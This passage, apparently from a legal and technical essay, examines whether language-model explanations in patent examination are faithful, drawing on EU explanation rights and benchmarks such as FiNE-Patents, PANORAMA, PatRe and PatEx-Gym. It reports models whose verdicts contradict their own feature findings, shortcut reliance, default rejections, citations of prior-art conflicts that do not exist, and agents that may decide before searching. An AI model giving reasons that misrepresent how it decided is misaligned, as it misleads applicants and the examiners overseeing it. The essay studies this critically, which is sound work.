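An office could try to define the procedure more loosely, explaining that it gave the model the claim and D1 and told it to compare them feature by feature. That would describe the instructions accurately, but a model can receive them and still rely on the titles, so the explanation would omit how the model actually reached its answer. Similarly, Dun & Bradstreet could hardly have satisfied the Court by explaining that it had told its software to assess creditworthiness.

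But the case was about credit scoring, where a firm may know which factors its program weighs. The Court did not have to decide how closely an explanation must match a neural network's internal workings. A later court could read "actually applied" as requiring only an honest account of the data and the method, particularly if the alternative was banning language models from making such decisions.

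The Court's suggestion, to state what change would have altered the result, looks more promising than a free-text rationale because an office can check such a statement by running the model again. It could check "if the claim had also contained feature (c), the result would have been different" or "if the title had been different, the claim would have passed". The second statement would embarrass the office but be extremely useful to the applicant. The experiments on whether a rationale predicts what a model does rest on the same idea.

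### Why patent applicants will rarely benefit

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet*, like the EPO's own rule on automated decisions, protects individuals, not companies. It also concerns personal data. An inventor's name is personal data, but the model in the example compares a method of sorting text with an earlier document.

An individual who files in their own name could cite *Nowak* (2017), in which the Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data. Like an exam answer, a patent claim reflects its author's thinking to some extent. But in *YS* (2014), a case about residence permits, the Court held that the legal analysis in an applicant's file was not itself personal data. That analysis seems closer to a patent refusal, which assesses the invention rather than the inventor.

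The requirement that no human took part excludes fewer decisions than it seems to. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a refusal signed by an examiner might still fall under the rule if the examiner simply went along with the model.

None of this binds the European Patent Office, which is outside the EU's legal order, but it could matter to a national office in a member state, such as Germany's.

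Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids some of these problems. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if certain high-risk systems were used, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions made by humans, so it would suit cases where an examiner signs a model's draft, because the applicant would learn what the model had contributed. But an office could describe the model's role accurately ("it drafted the objection") without knowing what had produced the draft, so this is not quite a right to faithful reasons.

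Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on listed high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not directly postpone Article 86, but the right in that article depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so the right would have little effect before those rules apply.

The date makes no difference to patent applicants, because patent examination is not on the list in Annex III of the Act. The list covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. The Commission can add new uses only within these areas, so including patent offices would probably take new legislation. The closest entry is for AI that helps a judicial authority research the facts and the law and apply the law to the facts. An examiner does much the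 same work, but a patent office is an administrative body. If a national court used the same model to help decide an appeal against the refusal, that use could be high-risk.

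## Novelty decisions checked feature by feature: the FiNE-Patents experiments

A court can order an office to explain the principles it actually applied, but it has no way to find out which principles a language model applied. Experiments can rule out some possibilities. Those closest to an examiner's daily work come from Knappich and colleagues, researchers at Bosch and two German universities. Their dataset, FiNE-Patents, requires a model to compare a real claim with a real earlier document and account for every feature of the claim. The language models they tested seem to avoid the most obvious shortcuts, but the models' verdicts often don't follow from the reasons they give.

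### Where the claims come from

Knappich and colleagues used an AI model that reads page images to extract from European examiners' written opinions the passage references for each feature. They started with about 364,000 applications in computing, speech processing, digital transmission and picture communication, and kept only those that the office eventually granted. About 4,400 of these had a usable novelty objection to the first claim and an earlier American or European patent document to compare it with.

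Each of these applications supplies two claims. The claim as filed is labelled "not novel" because the examiner found every feature of it in the earlier document. The claim as granted is labelled "novel" over the same document. The mail sorter would appear once with features (a) and (b), labelled "not novel", and once with (c) added, labelled "novel", both times with D1. The researchers then discarded more than half of the claims so that length would no longer predict the label. That left 3,658 claims, half of them novel. The researchers set aside 1,844 of the 3,658 for testing.

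Earlier datasets took their references from the search report, which is easier for a computer to read than the opinion. But only 19% of the passages cited in the reports also appear in the opinions. A report combines passages for several claims, and an examiner in a hurry may cite paragraphs 10 to 20 when only some of them matter. The opinion is a much better record of which paragraph the examiner matched to which feature.

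It is still an imperfect answer key. Examiners make mistakes, and nobody has measured how often a second team of experts would agree with them on these claims. The task is also easier than real examination because, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Novel or Not?*, the model receives the relevant document, whereas an examiner has to find it first.

### Three tasks, two workflows

For each claim, a model has three things to do:

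- Passage retrieval: list the passages that disclose each feature. The answer key is the examiner's citations.
- Novel feature identification: mark the features that the document does not disclose. The answer key is the text that the applicant added between filing and grant, which for the mail sorter is (c).
- Claim novelty prediction: give a verdict, "novel" or "not novel".

The researchers score the first two tasks by precision (P), the share of what the model marked that was right, and recall (R), the share of what it should have marked that it did mark. The F1 score combines them as 2PR / (P + R). If a model marks both (b) and (c) of the mail sorter as missing from D1, when only (c) is, its recall is 1, its precision is about one half and its F1 is about 0.67. (The actual scoring of novel features counts characters, so a long feature weighs more than a short one.)

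The text that applicants add to a claim is a reasonable but inexact stand-in for what is new, because they also add words to make the claim clearer or to answer an objection about inventive step.

In the single-step workflow, the model gets the claim and the whole document in one prompt, and returns a breakdown of the features and a verdict. The feature-by-feature workflow, which the researchers call hierarchical, is closer to how the EPO trains its examiners. It splits the claim into features and examines each in a separate call to the model. For the mail sorter, the model would look for sentence splitting in D1 in one call, the vectors in another, and the removal of near-duplicates in a third. Each call returns the relevant passages, a short summary, and a label of fully disclosed, partially disclosed or not disclosed. A last call receives the claim, the selected passages and the summaries,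 and returns the verdict. The hierarchical workflow uses over seven times as much input text as the single-step one.

The researchers tested only open-weight models, because patent examination requires confidentiality that is hard to guarantee once text is sent to an outside company. All were versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the largest has 397 billion parameters. The best models available now would probably get more verdicts right, so the differences between workflows are more informative than the scores themselves.

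### A classifier that never reads the prior art

Whether a claim is new depends on the prior art, so a system given only the claim should do no better than chance. Knappich and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on the claims and their labels alone, and it classified 75.2% of the test claims correctly. The best language model, which was also given the whole earlier document, scored 69.1% in a single pass and 70.7% when the researchers sampled several answers and combined them.

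BERT could do this because granted claims look different from claims as filed. The strongest difference is length. The researchers had already controlled for it by sorting claims into 100 length groups and keeping equal numbers of novel and not-novel claims in each. They had also deleted reference numerals, the bracketed numbers that link a claim to the drawings, as in "a device (10)". Granted claims had 12.1 of these on average, and claims as filed had 0.3.

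To find out what was left, they trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model whose weights a person can read. It reached 66.3%, again without the prior art. Some of its most important cues were phrases that drafters use to narrow a claim, such as "wherein", "characterized" and "in that the". Others were the technical field (some fields had more claims of one kind), the number of features and the amount of punctuation. BERT probably uses many of the same cues, since the two agree moderately often, but it must also use subtler ones to score nine points higher.

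A patent office that chose its software by accuracy would therefore choose BERT, whose verdicts cannot be based on legitimate reasons. Any reasons a language model then wrote for those verdicts would be pure post-rationalization.

The researchers found the same problem in the American examination records that Lim, Nam and colleagues (2025) collected in *PANORAMA*, where a claim can be allowable, obvious or not novel. They trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, on the claim text alone. Its F1 score, averaged over the three verdicts, was 41%, against about 32% for guessing. Of the 12 language models that Lim and colleagues had prompted, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher, at 45%.

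This comparison slightly favors XGBoost, because it was trained on thousands of past decisions and the prompted models were not. Three small models that Lim and colleagues trained on such decisions reached 48% to 52%. But these models may also have learned the cues that XGBoost found, so it is unclear how much of their score came from comparing documents.

### Do the language models use the same cues?

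A model may not use a shortcut that exists in its data, so each case has to be tested. Researchers have argued about this for years over a simpler task, natural language inference (NLI), which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone. But *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) found that when the first sentence was edited to change the right answer, models trained on both sentences could use the new context and override the cue in the second. A later and broader study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

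Knappich and colleagues did so with an adversarial test set. They took the test claims that BERT had got wrong and dropped some at random to keep the two labels equal in number, which left 278 claims. These claims have misleading surface features, such as a granted claim that looks like a first draft. BERT scores 0% on them by construction, and the logistic regression's score falls from 66.3% to 36.3%, so it clearly relies on some of the same cues. A language model that relied on those cues should also score lower on this set.

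None of the language models' scores fell by much. The largest model went from 69.1% to 65.1% in a single pass, and a smaller one, Qwen3-30B, rose from 61.4% to 62.2%. With only 278 claims, luck alone can move a score by five or six points, so both changes could be due to chance.

In the FiNE-Patents experiments, the language models also agree with BERT only weakly on the full test set and less often than chance on the adversarial one. The adversarial result adds no information beyond the models' accuracy, because BERT is wrong about every adversarial claim. A model that is right about 65% of those claims must therefore disagree with BERT on exactly that 65%.

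The difference probably arose because BERT was trained on 1,454 labelled claims and could learn from them that "wherein" goes with "novel", while the language models got no examples. If so, the language models could lose this protection once an office trains them on its own past decisions, an obvious step for an office with millions of them.

There is also some evidence that the language models use the earlier document. When the researchers withheld it from Qwen3-30B, single-step accuracy dropped from 61.4% to 53.7%, so most of the model's advantage over guessing came from the document. With the claim alone, the model still did slightly better than guessing. The researchers did not report this test for the largest model.

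These tests don't rule out other shortcuts. BERT had no access to the earlier documents, so the adversarial set can only expose cues that are visible in the claim. A model that returned "not novel" whenever the claim and the document had similar titles or shared a lot of vocabulary would pass both tests without comparing a single feature with a passage. It would do about as well on the adversarial claims as on the rest, and it would do worse without the document.

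A model might also recognise a granted claim from its training data, since granted patents are public. The researchers searched for 100 of their claims in the largest publicly searchable training corpus and found none. But that corpus was used to train a different model, and Qwen's training data is not public.

### Better reasons, worse verdicts

Working feature by feature made the models much better at finding what was new in a claim but, in most cases, worse at deciding whether the claim was new. In the table, "added text found" is the recall for novel features, the average share of the applicant's added text that the model marked as missing from the earlier document. The right answer was "novel" for 49.5% of the test claims.

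| Model and workflow | Novel-feature F1 | Added text found | Claims judged novel | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning, single step | 39.1 | 44.0% | 3.2% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, single step | 38.6 | 44.9% | 69.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, feature by feature | 53.7 | 73.8% | 88.5% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, single step | 44.7 | 52.7% | 50.8% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, feature by feature | 59.7 | 81.8% | 30.2% | 63.3% |

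Working feature by feature raised the largest model's novel-feature F1 from 44.7 to 59.7 but lowered its verdict accuracy from 69.1% to 63.3%. The smaller model, working feature by feature, found novel features better than a model 13 times its size did in a single step. Some of the smaller model's gain comes from how the workflow splits the claim, which is normally at semicolons and line breaks. When the researchers had the smaller model split the claim instead, its F1 was 48.2, still well above its single-step score of 38.6.

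Passage retrieval improved only slightly. At the level of single features, the largest model's F1 rose from 19.2 to 20.9, about double the 10.6 of a method that picks the passages most similar to the feature. For a given feature, the examiner had cited only about one in six of the passages the model listed. This probably understates the model's performance, because an examiner who finds two paragraphs that disclose a feature may cite only one. On a softer score, which gives partial credit for passages worded like the cited ones, the model gets 44.1, but random picking gets 22.4.

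It is odd that verdicts got worse while the feature analysis got better, because the legal test for novelty makes one a simple function of the other. Write N(f) = 1 when feature f is missing from the document. Then

N(claim) = 1 if N(f) = 1 for at least one f, and 0 otherwise.

One possible cause is that errors on individual features add up. A claim in the dataset has about six features. If a model wrongly marks one disclosed feature in ten as missing, and the errors are independent, it will find at least one missing feature in 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of the claims that are not new. That fits the smaller model, which judged 88.5% of claims novel, but the largest model erred in the opposite direction, judging only 30.2% novel.

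The published totals imply that the largest model judged about 70% of the granted claims novel in a single step, but only about 43% when it worked feature by feature. Yet the feature-by-feature workflow found 81.8% of the added text on average, which requires the model to have marked some added text as missing in at least 81.8% of the granted claims. So in more than a third of the granted claims, the model found a feature that the document lacked and still returned "not novel".

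Much the same happened with no handover between separate calls, when the smaller model without extended reasoning gave its breakdown and verdict in a single response. It judged only 3.2% of all claims novel. It also found 44% of the added text, so it must have marked a missing feature in at least 44% of the granted claims. In more than a third of the granted claims, then, its breakdown again marks a feature as missing but its verdict is "not novel".

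The paper does not report these calculations. The models could label a feature "partially disclosed", which the scoring may count as missing, and a model may have treated partial disclosure as enough to defeat a claim. In law it isn't, so the verdict would still be wrong on the model's own findings, but the mistake would be easier to understand.

For the mail sorter, such a response would read "D1 does not disclose feature (c). Claim 1 is not novel." An applicant could rebut this in one sentence by pointing out the contradiction. If a drafting tool wrote the letter to fit the verdict, it would remove the contradiction, and the applicant would never learn that the model had found feature (c) missing from D1.

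When the smaller model's last call received the summaries from the earlier calls, it got 57.9% of verdicts right. Without the summaries it got 61.5%, practically the same as in a single step. Knappich and colleagues suspect that the summaries add noise or bias. When they replaced the passages the model had selected with the examiner's own citations, accuracy was 61.6%, so the model's wrong verdicts do not come mainly from failing to find the right paragraphs.

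### What the scores leave open about faithfulness

Knappich and colleagues do not measure faithfulness, and their F1 scores can't be used to measure it. The scores compare a model's reasons with an examiner's, so they measure whether the reasons are correct and grounded. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human answer keys to test faithfulness, because an explanation should also account for a wrong decision. If a model rejects the three-feature claim because it misreads paragraph 18, and its rationale contains that misreading, the rationale is faithful but scores badly. A model could also score very well with an unfaithful rationale, by reproducing the examiner's citations perfectly when it had actually based its decision on the similarity of titles.

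The contradictions between breakdown and verdict are more useful evidence, but they can only show that the breakdown was not the basis for a verdict, never that it was. When the breakdown lists a feature as missing and the verdict is still "not novel", something else must have settled the verdict. For the small model without extended reasoning, that was fairly clearly a general tendency to answer "not novel", which it did for almost 97% of claims. An applicant refused by that model would receive a finding for every feature, but no indication that the model refuses nearly everyone.

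When the breakdown and the verdict agree, the experiments don't show whether one produced the other. Withholding the earlier document shows that the document as a whole affected the verdicts, but not that paragraph 15, which the rationale cites, made any difference. Testing that would require deleting or rewriting paragraph 15 and running the model again.

The comparison with and without summaries is a little closer to such a test. Adding the summaries raised the share of claims judged novel from 75.3% to 88.5%, so the verdict depends on this text to some degree, which is roughly the condition Jia and colleagues call necessity. But perhaps any paragraph that discusses what a document lacks makes the model more likely to answer "novel", whatever the paragraph concludes.

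Repeated sampling, which combines the answers from several runs, gave the highest accuracy of any language model in the study, 70.7%. But two runs may reach the same verdict for different reasons. An office using this method would have to pick one rationale to send to the applicant, and that rationale would not fully explain how the combined verdict was reached.

It might be better to have software decide the verdict instead of a model. The software could apply the legal rule to the feature findings and return "novel" whenever one of them is "not disclosed". The verdict would then depend on the breakdown, and an applicant who overturned the finding on feature (b) would overturn the refusal. Knappich and colleagues don't report how accurate this would be, and with six features per claim the errors could add up quickly. It would also leave open why the model found that paragraph 15 discloses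 (b), but that is a narrower question, and an examiner can check the finding by reading the paragraph.

### Explanations that seem reasonable

An earlier study sponsored by the Japan Patent Office, *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (Ikoma and Mitamura, 2025), reached a more positive conclusion about models' explanations. Ikoma and Mitamura gave models claims from US computing patent applications, along with the paragraphs the examiner had cited against them. As in FiNE-Patents, the original claims counted as not novel and the amended ones as novel.

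The researchers then assessed the explanations in 20 random outputs from their best set-up for comparing claims with cited text, Llama 3 70B with two worked examples in its prompt. The model had 14 verdicts right, and the researchers noted "Reasonable explanation" for 13 of those. They found no statements without a basis in the claim or the cited text. They concluded that the explanations were accurate enough to help people understand how a claim relates to the prior art.

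That may well be true, and it would make the explanations useful to an examiner. But ratings like these measure whether an explanation is plausible and grounded, not whether it is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because they could take a sensible-looking explanation as a sign that the answer was probably right. Yet the highlights would have no connection to how the system works. The pattern in the 20 patent cases is similar, since none of the six wrong verdicts came with an explanation that the researchers called reasonable.

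A heavy bias towards answering "novel" could also explain the same 20 cases, and much more simply. The model gave that answer 18 times, and 12 of the claims were in fact novel. A model with such a bias would have got those 12 right whatever explanation it wrote. It could also have written a sensible explanation easily, because an amended claim usually contains a feature that the cited paragraphs lack, and the model only has to mention it.

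In one of the 12, the model reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. The claim concerned a way of running computer instructions and included a "latent modification instruction". The cited text described a "speculative instruction prefix", which the examiner had treated as an example of one. The model missed this connection, but the amended claim was novel anyway, so scoring only the verdict would have counted this as a success.

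The accuracy figures are a stronger reason for doubt. Given two worked examples and asked to explain first, GPT-4o got 72.9% of verdicts right from the claim alone but only 53.8% when it also had the cited paragraphs. Llama 3 70B went from 70.4% to 62.4%. Both models did better without the evidence that was supposed to decide the case, whereas accuracy fell when Knappich and colleagues removed the document.

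Claim length probably explains much of this. In the raw training data, novel claims averaged 216 words and the others 112. Ikoma and Mitamura evened out the lengths in their training and validation data, but their published counts suggest that they left the test claims as they were. The two worked examples may have helped the models pick up the pattern, but GPT-4o got about 65% right from the claim alone without any examples. So prompted language models can apparently benefit from strong enough cues in the claim. Their good behaviour on FiNE-Patents may owe quite a lot to the researchers' care in removing the strongest cues. In a patent office's real caseload, claim lengths would differ.

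According to an appendix to the study, when the models were asked to answer "Novel" or "Non-Novel", they often wrote an appropriate explanation and then chose the wrong label. The researchers therefore renamed the second label "Found". This mismatch may be the study's most relevant observation for patent offices. Somebody who rated only the explanations would have approved of those outputs, but a patent office could have sent an applicant a refusal with a sound explanation of why the claim was new.

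## Rejections and whole office actions: PANORAMA, PEDANTIC, PatRe and PatEx-Gym

Ikoma and Mitamura could notice sound explanations with the wrong label only because they had asked the models to explain. Early research on automated examination didn't require explanations. The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset of 2023 introduced acceptance prediction, in which a model reads an application's abstract or claims and predicts whether the office will accept it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PatRe*, object that such predictions come without any analysis. An applicant given only a 30% chance of acceptance would have no reasoning to dispute. The model also gets no prior art, so it can learn only what accepted applications tend to look like, much as BERT did with granted claims.

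Later datasets require models to do more of an examiner's work: giving the legal ground and the reasons, writing the whole office action and, most recently, doing the search that comes before it.

### The right paragraph and the wrong verdict

Lim and colleagues released PANORAMA in October 2025. The models they tested are now several generations old, but their dataset is still useful because it separates finding the evidence from judging it. It contains 8,143 US examination records from 2015 to 2024, each with the original claims, the documents the examiner cited, the first rejection and the later allowance. Models have three tasks:

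- Out of eight documents, pick those the examiner cited against a claim.
- Out of five paragraphs in a cited document, pick the one the examiner relied on.
- Given the claim and the cited paragraphs, decide whether the claim is not novel, obvious or allowable.

GPT-4o was fairly good at finding evidence. It picked exactly the right document for 80% of novelty rejections, and exactly the right set of documents for 27% of obviousness rejections. It picked the examiner's paragraph 56% of the time, when guessing would succeed 20% of the time. (Its headline score of 63% includes half credit for paragraphs that the examiner had cited against a different claim.)

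GPT-4o's average F1 on the legal verdict was 34.7%, barely above the 32.3% for guessing, even though its input included the examiner's own paragraphs.

The errors followed a pattern. The table shows how often three leading models agreed with the examiner, with and without a chain of thought.

| Model | Chain of thought | Right when not novel | Right when obvious | Right when allowable | Right overall |
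|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 24.7% | 74.5% | 9.4% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 21.2% | 24.0% | 72.4% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 68.1% | 33.8% | 15.4% | 39.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 48.7% | 53.5% | 34.8% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 92.1% | 7.9% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 51.5% | 33.1% | 15.3% | 34.8% |

Without a chain of thought, each model tended to give the same answer. GPT-4o usually answered "obvious", and Gemini nearly always answered "not novel". Examiners had found 1,453 of the 2,884 test claims obvious, so a program that always answered "obvious" would have been right on 50.4% of them, more than any of the 12 models that Lim and colleagues prompted.

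Reasoning before answering helped Claude and Gemini, mostly by making their answers less one-sided. It made GPT-4o worse, because its most common answer changed from "obvious" to "allowable". This change may have happened because writing out a comparison draws attention to what each document lacks. A model that notes that D1 lacks feature (c) may stop there and allow the mail-sorter claim, without checking whether a skilled person would have taken (c) from D2.

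Asking for written reasoning changed a great many verdicts, which is some evidence that the reasoning matters. But GPT-4o's verdicts mostly moved in one direction, suggesting that one general tendency replaced another.

Lim and colleagues also tried a more detailed prompt, loosely based on the USPTO's guidelines, with a rule that a claim is obvious if one document discloses at least 70% of its features and the rest are routine. US law has no such percentage. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 32.2% to 38.7%, perhaps because the rule pushed it back towards "obvious", while Claude's fell from 45.4% to 43.0%.

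The researchers then compared the models' reasons with the examiners' and reported that models whose reasons were more similar tended to score higher, but the support for this is mixed. Claude had the best verdicts and the highest similarity on a measure that compares texts as vectors, but it came third from last on the measure of shared word sequences. Neither measure can detect whether a reason is correct, since "D1 discloses feature (c)" and "D1 does not disclose feature (c)" would count as almost identical.

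The examiner's reasons are also not always clear. Seven patent professionals checked how GPT-4o had converted 100 rejections into structured data, with three reading each document. The conversion was accurate for 92.5% of claims. But the three readers fully agreed on the verdict, legal ground, cited documents and reasons for only about two-thirds of the claims, partly because the office actions were ambiguous.

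### Reasons for calling a claim unclear

An examiner can also reject a claim for being unclear, which US law calls indefiniteness. In the mail-sorter claim, which covers dropping a sentence "whose vector nearly duplicates an earlier one", an examiner might object to the word "nearly" unless the description explains how similar the vectors must be. The objection needs no prior art, so it is a simpler test of whether a model has the right reasons.

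*PEDANTIC* (Knappich, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) contains 14,536 claims from US applications on language processing. Examiners had rejected half of them as indefinite. The most common objections concerned undefined terms and references to something the claim had not introduced, such as "the label" with no earlier mention of a label.

Two versions of Qwen 2.5 received the claim and two tools, one for looking up other claims and one for searching the description. Each model had to state how likely the claim was to be rejected and list possible reasons, with a confidence for each.

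Another model, Gemma 3 27B, then compared every reason on the model's list with every reason the examiner had given. It first wrote down what the two had in common and how they differed, then graded from 1 to 5 whether they pointed to the same problem. If pᵢ is the probability that Gemma assigned to grade i, with the five probabilities adding up to 1, the similarity is

sim = 100 × (Σ i·pᵢ − 1) / 4.

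If Gemma is evenly split between grades 4 and 5, for example, the similarity is 87.5. A score of 75 or more counts as a match. One examiner objected that "right before" was a relative term with no standard for measuring it. Qwen raised the same objection more briefly and scored 100. In another case, the examiner objected that "each highlight in the second pane" implied several highlights when the claim had introduced only one. Qwen's closest reason, that "highlight panel" was not clearly defined, scored 25.

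This is a sensible use of a model as a judge, because the question is narrow and a person can easily check the answer.

The smaller Qwen model found 35.4% of the examiners' reasons and the larger one found 25.0%. Only 7.7% of the smaller model's reasons and 4.0% of the larger model's matched an examiner's. The 35.4% is less impressive than it seems, because a model that lists every conceivable defect will find many of the real ones.

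Finding more of the right reasons did not lead to better verdicts. The smaller model got 54.4% of verdicts right and the larger one 55.3%, while logistic regression on simple text features got 57.2%. One of the regression's strongest predictors was how many of the claim's words also appear in the description. It also rated easier-to-read claims as more likely to be unclear. Knappich and colleagues suggest that this makes some sense, since removing ambiguity often makes a text more complicated, but an examiner could hardly give readability as a reason for rejecting a claim.

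The models' confidence showed the same disconnect between reasons and verdicts. When a model was more confident in a reason, the examiner was more likely to have given a similar one, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.51, but the models' confidence in the verdict had no clear relationship to whether the verdict was right.

In law, a claim is indefinite if even one of the objections is valid. If objection j is valid with probability qⱼ and the objections are independent, the probability that the claim is indefinite is

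1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₘ).

Five doubtful objections, each with a 15% chance of succeeding, make rejection 56% likely if they are independent. The Qwen models stated the likelihood of rejection separately, so it could be inconsistent with the objections they listed. As with novelty, software could compute the verdict from the reasons instead, although the objections to a claim are rarely independent.

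### Writing the whole office action

In May 2026, PatRe extended the task to writing complete office actions. It contains 480 US patents with their full correspondence, including 1,075 office actions. For each office action, a model receives the current claims and, in later rounds, the applicant's reply and the earlier history.

Wang and colleagues tested three settings in PatRe. In the first, the model gets no prior art. In the second, it gets the references the examiner cited, along with those the applicant supplied and the examiner considered. In the third, it has to choose from a pool of up to ten documents, some from the real case and some from a keyword search.

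The references made little difference to accuracy. GPT-5-mini made the right decision 51.4% of the time without references, 50.0% with the examiner's own and 52.7% with the mixed pool. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 50.0%, 46.4% and 52.8%. About 44.6% of the office actions were allowances, so a program that always allowed the claims would have been right almost as often.

The references did help models cite the right sections of the patent statute. The share of cited sections that matched the examiner's rose from 45.1% to 49.2% for GPT-5-mini and from 46.6% to 56.3% for Gemini. The references made the office actions look more like the examiners' but did not improve the decisions.

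This suggests that the references often had little to do with the decision, but they could also have corrected some decisions and made an equal number wrong, leaving the accuracy unchanged. Comparing each decision with and without references would show whether this happened. The models also seem to have received only summaries of the references, which may lack the crucial paragraph. In addition, a decision counted as wrong if the model called a rejection final when the examiner's was not, a mistake that has little to do with prior art. Such mistakes accounted for more than a third of the errors by LLaMA 3.3 70B, which was right only 9.7% of the time with the examiner's references.

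The models also often rejected applications that the examiner had allowed, citing nonexistent conflicts with the prior art.

Wang and colleagues found that models tend to use template legal language where there is no real technical problem to discuss. In one of their examples, a model without references examined a telescopic support leg. It rejected claims 1 to 10 as indefinite because the specification, the detailed description of the invention, supposedly explained the clamping mechanism too vaguely. But the prompt supplied only the claims, not the specification. The rejection also ended with a phrase about "undue experimentation", which belongs to a different legal requirement. A later draft in the same example begins with a statement that the applicant has cancelled claims 1 to 12, then rejects claims 1 to 10 again in the same words.

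That rejection names the drive tube, the locking piece and the expansion member, so it might well be specific enough to satisfy the notice requirement in *Jung*. Nobody checked the specification before issuing the rejection, but the applicant would have to go through it to show that it does explain the clamping.

The same models wrote much better replies for applicants. This task is probably easier, since the rejection already lists the points to answer. A patent office might benefit from having a second model argue against a draft rejection before the examiner signs it. If the reply pointed out that claims 1 to 10 no longer exist, for example, the examiner would be unlikely to send the draft.

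### Agents that search for themselves

PatEx-Gym, published in October 2026 by much the same team, also leaves the search to the model. It contains 1,000 first office actions from the USPTO and a collection of about a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers. The model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. It can search by keyword or by meaning, but the results show only bibliographic data, titles and abstracts, so it has to open a document to read more, such as the claims. It can find only documents published before the application's filing date. It must submit an office action and a list of references within 50 steps.

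Wang and colleagues tracked each reference that the examiner had cited. The table's right-hand columns show how many of these references appeared in the agent's search results, how many the agent opened and how many it cited.

| Model | Right decisions | Found in search | Opened | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.6% | 35.5% | 21.8% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.0% | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% |
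| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.9% | 44.1% | 26.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.9% | 27.6% | 15.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.7% | 23.2% | 12.1% | 12.0% |

Qwen3.6-27B made the most correct decisions of any model tested, but cited only 19.5% of the examiners' references. Claude Opus 5 made nearly the same number of correct decisions and cited 32.4%, so an office that looked only at decisions would consider the two models equally good.

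This is probably because most of the right answers were rejections. Even in PatRe, where the office eventually granted every application, about 55% of the office actions were rejections. The share is probably much higher in PatEx-Gym, which contains only first office actions, because many applicants get an allowance only after amending their claims. Eight of the 12 general-purpose models scored between 83.7% and 87.6%, even though the share of the examiners' references they cited ranged from 16.8% to 32.4%. One would expect scores this close if rejecting nearly everything were enough to score well.

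The low reference scores don't necessarily mean that the agents chose bad references. An examiner cites a few documents that are enough for the rejection, and others might have worked just as well. If another company's patent also describes splitting letters into sentences and computing a vector for each, an agent could cite it in place of D1 and write a sound rejection of the two-feature claim, but PatEx-Gym would count D1 as missed. The 32.4% therefore measures agreement with one examiner, and the share of valid references could be much higher. It could also be lower, because an agent may cite the examiner's document for something that document does not disclose.

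### What a log can prove

The software around the agent records every query, result and document the agent opens. No comparable record exists for a human examiner. The USPTO's acting head of patents expects agents to begin doing examiners' preparatory work, and if they do, offices would need a similar record. Such a record is useful evidence about the basis of a decision, but it mostly shows what the agent did not rely on.

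Suppose an office action rejects the two-feature claim because paragraph 15 of D1 discloses computing a vector for each sentence. If, according to the log, the agent saw only D1's title and abstract, it did not get that statement from reading paragraph 15 during the examination. It may have guessed from the abstract or remembered D1 from its training data. In either case, the citation misrepresents how the agent arrived at the statement. Software could flag every citation to a document the agent never opened, so an examiner would not have to read the draft to find them.

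The order of an agent's actions can also reveal post-rationalization. If the agent wrote the rejection before it opened D1, D1's text cannot have led to the rejection.

The agent's queries are also informative. In one case study, the agent split a claim into several concepts, searched for each separately, reworded its queries, checked the documents it found and gave each document a different role in the rejection. In another, the examiner's reference appeared in the results, but the agent never opened it. Both office actions could read equally well, but the log from the second case shows that the agent stopped too early.

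Logs may be most valuable when the agent allows a claim, because an allowance depends on a good search having found nothing, while a rejection can cite a paragraph. If the agent allowed the three-feature mail-sorter claim after two queries that both left out near-duplicate sentences, the search would have given it almost no basis for doing so, and the allowance itself might not show this.

Showing that a document did affect the decision is much harder. Opening D1 puts its text into the model's input, but the decision may still depend on the similarity of the titles rather than on that text. The software also condenses earlier material when the input gets too long, so an agent that opened D1 at step 5 and wrote the office action at step 45 may have been working from a summary that omitted paragraph 15.

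The model may also decide before it searches. If it has a strong tendency to reject, it could lean toward rejection from the start and spend its 50 steps looking for documents to cite. The log would still look like a diligent examination, with queries, then documents, then a rejection that cites them. The Commerce Department's staff also did real work when they looked for a rationale for the census question. The log includes the reasoning the agent wrote between steps, which might reveal an early decision, but that reasoning may also be unfaithful.

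As with FiNE-Patents, only a rerun with an altered D1 could show whether D1 mattered. PatEx-Gym would make this fairly easy, because its documents come from a fixed collection that researchers could edit. A single rerun might not be enough, since the agent could take a different path by chance.

The value of logs could also fall once developers train agents on them. Wang and colleagues had a larger model, GLM-5.3, carry out 10,000 searches, discarded the unusable ones and scored the rest on four points:

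- whether the agent opened documents that ranked high in its results
- whether its queries changed in response to what it had read
- whether the passages it had opened supported what it wrote about each reference
- whether the office action dealt with every claim and gave proper grounds

One search beat another if it scored higher on at least three of the four. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the roughly 3,000 searches with the most wins. After training, the model found 38.7% of the examiners' references, up from 23.2%, and cited 18.2% of them, up from 12.0%. Training on 3,000 random searches left the share it cited unchanged, so the selection helped.

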